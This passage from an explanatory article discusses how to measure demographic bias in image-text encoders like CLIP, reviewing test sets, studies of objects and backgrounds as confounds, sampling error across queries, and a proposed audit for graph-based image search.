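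Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, most of which it then rejected, and roughly $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Payment attracts fraud, and the team removed 3,848 pictures that the people shown may not have submitted themselves. The team also searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people, found 14 of them online and removed those too. A few of the "self-reported" labels may therefore still come from somebody else.

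On FHIBE, CLIP matched people who use "he" to a gender-neutral description with a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for people who use "she". It also predicted rural scenes more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. The rural result would not be a bias if their pictures were taken in rural places more often.

| Test set | Question it suits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Whom does a neutral query favour when little but the face is visible? | Includes children |
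| Chicago Face Database | Does an association remain when clothes and background are identical? | Few people, no real scenes |
| PHASE | Does the encoder match captions equally well for each group? | Some groups have fewer than 30 pictures |
| PATA | Do flattering or offensive captions favour a group within a scene? | Small scenes |
| FACET | Does the encoder recognise the same job or activity equally well? | Three times as many men as women |
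| FHIBE | Does a finding hold with self-reported labels, and what else in the pictures could explain it? | Several pictures of each person |

People who sent in pictures of themselves contributed about six each on average, so the top 100 search results could show fewer than 20 different people. An auditor could keep one picture per person, but that would make the collection much smaller.

Which group a model serves better can depend on the test set. Xiang and colleagues found that person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE and for people with lighter skin on FACET. They traced errors to features such as posture and how much of the body was visible. For one detector, the difference by skin tone was no longer significant in FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body.

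### What if objects and backgrounds drive the score?

Women and men also appear with different objects and in different places, so a gender score may partly measure those differences instead of gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota and colleagues tested this on four sets of labelled photographs (PHASE, FACET, COCO-gender and MIAP).

In the first test, classifiers were trained to guess a person's gender from a single feature of a picture, where chance would give 50% accuracy. They reached 71 to 81% from a list of the objects in the picture, 58 to 66% from the background with the person blacked out, and 56 to 68% from the colours of the picture shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They did no better than chance from lighting on most of the datasets.

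They then altered the pictures, each time at three strengths:

- **Colour:** they shifted the hues.
- **Lighting:** they changed the brightness.
- **Objects:** they blacked out 10, 20 or 30% of the objects, but never a person.
- **Background:** they blurred everything except the person.

When people looked at 200 of the most strongly altered pictures, the gender they saw matched the original label at least 99.5% of the time.

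For search, the team ran 182 neutral queries, 85 with adjectives and 97 with occupations, on five encoders. The test sets had equal numbers of women and men, and the team scored the results with MaxSkew@1000. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the score of CLIP ViT-B/32 by 16.6% on average, and the weakest blur changed it by 43% on PHASE. Changes in colour mostly moved the scores by less than 5%, and changes in lighting moved them even less. Models that answer questions about pictures were more sensitive, and the weakest blur shifted their scores by up to 175%.

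The percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. The appendix to *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* lists the scores themselves. These are the values for CLIP ViT-B/32, with the approximate share of the results that goes to the larger group:

| Test set | Original pictures | 10% of objects blacked out | Background slightly blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 0.126 (57%) | 0.112 (56%) | 0.142 (58%) |
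| FACET | 0.160 (59%) | 0.127 (57%) | 0.172 (59%) |
| MIAP | 0.204 (61%) | 0.171 (59%) | 0.213 (62%) |
| PHASE | 0.180 (60%) | 0.158 (59%) | 0.250 (64%) |

The 43% shift is thus a change from about 60% to 64% of the results. For one question-answering model, a 166% shift meant that the gap between women and men grew from 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points.

For nearly every encoder and test set, hiding objects reduced the skew and blurring the background increased it. Objects therefore seem to add to the skew and backgrounds to dilute it, perhaps because blurring the background leaves the encoder with little besides the person.

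Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests reflect a model's response to non-gender features, such as objects in the image, rather than gender bias. Their search data support a weaker claim, since CLIP ViT-B/32 still had 77 to 86% of its original skew with 30% of the objects hidden. Hiding all the objects might remove more of the skew, but the detected objects include clothes such as skirts, which are hardly separate from gender.

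Men may fill a results page because of their faces or because of the tools they are holding. The cause makes no difference to somebody looking at the results, but it matters to an operator choosing a correction, since removing gender from the vectors may leave the effect of the tools.

The alterations also changed which models looked least biased, though among the encoders this mostly affected those with nearly equal scores. On COCO-gender, SigLIP was the most skewed of the five however much the team blurred the background. The length of the result lists is another limit. COCO-gender and MIAP have about 1,500 women each, so a balanced set has at most about 3,100 pictures, and 1,000 results are about a third of it. A bias score for that many results gives little information about a first page of ten.

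Hirota and colleagues don't think a set of real photographs can be free of these cues, because nobody can label and balance every feature. They advise auditors to choose pictures with these cues in mind and to report each bias score with its average percentage change when the pictures are altered.

Their example shows a problem with percentages. They would regard a model with a bias of 0.05 and a change of 10% as more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a change of 50%. But a 50% increase raises the second model's bias only to 0.045, and a 10% decrease lowers the first model's bias to the same value, so within these ranges the second model is never the more biased one. Reporting the lowest and highest scores across all versions of the pictures would be better.

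### Does a good overall score hold for every kind of picture?

Ramos and colleagues compared 29 CLIP models on PHASE's full validation set and on particular kinds of picture within it. They sorted each model's image vectors into six clusters of similar pictures, matched the clusters across models, and kept the groups of at least 100 pictures that every model had put together. This left five groups: watermarked pictures, sports, music, people walking, and guitars. They measured bias with their score for unequal recall between women and men, which concerns accuracy rather than who appears in a list.

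A model's overall bias rank was a poor guide to its rank on one kind of picture. Of the 29 models, the fourth least biased overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. The rank correlation was 0.59 for watermarked pictures, 0.29 for music, 0.16 for walking, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars, and only the correlation for watermarked pictures was statistically significant.

The guitar example is not surprising, because there would be about an even chance of finding at least one such case if ranks within the five groups were unrelated to overall ranks. The correlations are better evidence, though small samples could also explain them. If 30 of a group's 100 pictures show women, the recall for women has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which could easily reorder models with similar scores. The guitar pictures gave no usable score for skin tone.

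Ramos and colleagues could check this by splitting each group at random into two halves and ranking the models on each half. If a group's two rankings agreed with each other but not with the overall ranking, the bias would really differ between kinds of picture. Under either explanation, a shop that sells musical instruments should test its encoder on many pictures of musicians.

### How many queries are enough?

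Suppose that gender has no influence on a ranking and that half the pictures show women. If the k results are like independent draws, women's share of them has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / k)

If each of ten results independently has an even chance of showing a woman, the share of women has a standard error of 0.16, so a list with three or seven women is not unusual. Averaging over 200 independent queries divides this error by √200, to 0.011. An average of 45% women would then be more than four standard errors from an even split, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

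| Results per query | Standard error, one query | Standard error, 200 queries | Average MaxSkew@k from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.025 |

Adding queries doesn't lower the values in the last column, because MaxSkew@k ignores the direction of an imbalance. For short lists, an auditor should therefore average the women's share instead, and also check individual queries, since opposite skews can cancel out in the average.

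Queries are rarely independent, however. "Doctor", "physician" and "surgeon" return many of the same pictures, and all queries search the same collection. If women's shares in different queries have a correlation of ρ, the standard error for 200 queries becomes

0.16 × √( (1 + 199ρ) / 200 )

If the correlation between queries is ρ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.05, and the 200 queries give about as much information as ten independent ones. The average of 45% women would then be quite compatible with chance. Two hundred varied queries are therefore much better than 20 occupations in ten wordings each.

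An operator who only wants to know what these 200 queries return from today's collection can count the results, and that count has no sampling error. Sampling error arises when the operator draws conclusions about other queries, a future collection or the encoder in general.

Extreme cases can also distort an average. Seth and colleagues also report MinSkew, which uses the most under-represented group instead of the most over-represented one. For CLIP, gender and offensive captions on FairFace, MinSkew@1000 averaged −7.71, which would leave the smaller group with about a two-thousandth of its target share. But MaxSkew@1000 was 0.36 for the same queries, so the larger group had roughly 70% of the places. Probably at least one caption returned nobody of one gender, and the tiny number that a program puts in place of zero dominated the average. After their correction, MinSkew was −0.22, but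 most of that apparent improvement could come from one caption's results.

### How could an operator check a system that uses a graph?

None of the six test sets includes links between items, so an operator has to use the system's own collection. The check below combines methods from the two literatures.

1. **Measure the links.** Draw 1,000 links at random and label the people at both ends. Calculate the same-group link share separately for pictures of men and of women, and compare how many links each group has. Graph researchers have published both the measure and a condition for when averaging strengthens a group difference, but they tested that condition on social networks.
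2. **Run a probe before and after neighbour averaging.** Train a simple classifier to predict gender from the frozen vectors, then train another on the averaged ones, and compare their AUCs on pictures that neither has seen. This adapts the experiment by Lin and colleagues, who probed two trained networks on social-network data. Here the encoder stays the same, so any change comes from the averaging. The training and test pictures should have no links or neighbours in common, because averaging would otherwise mix information from one set into the other.
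3. **Count the people in the results with the graph off and on.** Use the same neutral queries in both runs and record the groups' shares of the top 10, 50, 100 and 1,000. Studies of image retrieval count results in this way, but without a graph.
4. **Repeat the count with a randomly rewired graph.** Pick two links, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B, unless that would link an item to itself or duplicate a link. Continue until hardly any of the original links remain. Every item keeps its number of links but gets random neighbours. Do this about 20 times to see how much the results vary.
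5. **Measure accuracy in every run.** Use ordinary captions as queries and check how often the system finds the right picture. Random links can make the results fairer simply by making them worse.

The comparison of the three kinds of run in steps 3 and 4 is inferred from the published work and is not an established test for image search.

The earlier example of neighbour averaging, with ten links per picture, a same-group link share of 0.8 and a starting gap of 0.2 in men's favour, shows what the outcome might look like. If each picture counts as much as each of its neighbours, men would fill these shares of the top 1%:

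| Graph | Men in the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Off | 63% |
| On | 76% |
| Randomly rewired | 54% |

The graph raises men's share by 13 points compared with no graph, which is the change users see. Averaging over the rewired graph reduces the skew, so the choice of neighbours accounts for a 22-point difference between the two graphs. An operator who found such a pattern could keep the averaging and change the links.

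Random rewiring disrupts product categories as well as the gender pattern. For example, a football boot may end up linked to a saucepan. A stricter version swaps links only if A and C share a product category and B and D do too, so each item keeps neighbours from the same categories as before. If the skew stays near 76%, the categories explain most of it. If it falls towards 54%, the links follow gender even within categories.

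Comparing the skew at different cut-offs helps to locate its cause. A general difference in scores between the groups would produce a skew that declines gradually from the top 10 to the top 1,000. If the skew appears only in the top 10, a few well-connected pictures may be turning up in many lists. The operator can check this by counting how many different pictures fill the top places across all queries.

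If the probe and the counts disagree, the counts should decide whether a search system's graph needs correcting, because they measure what users see.
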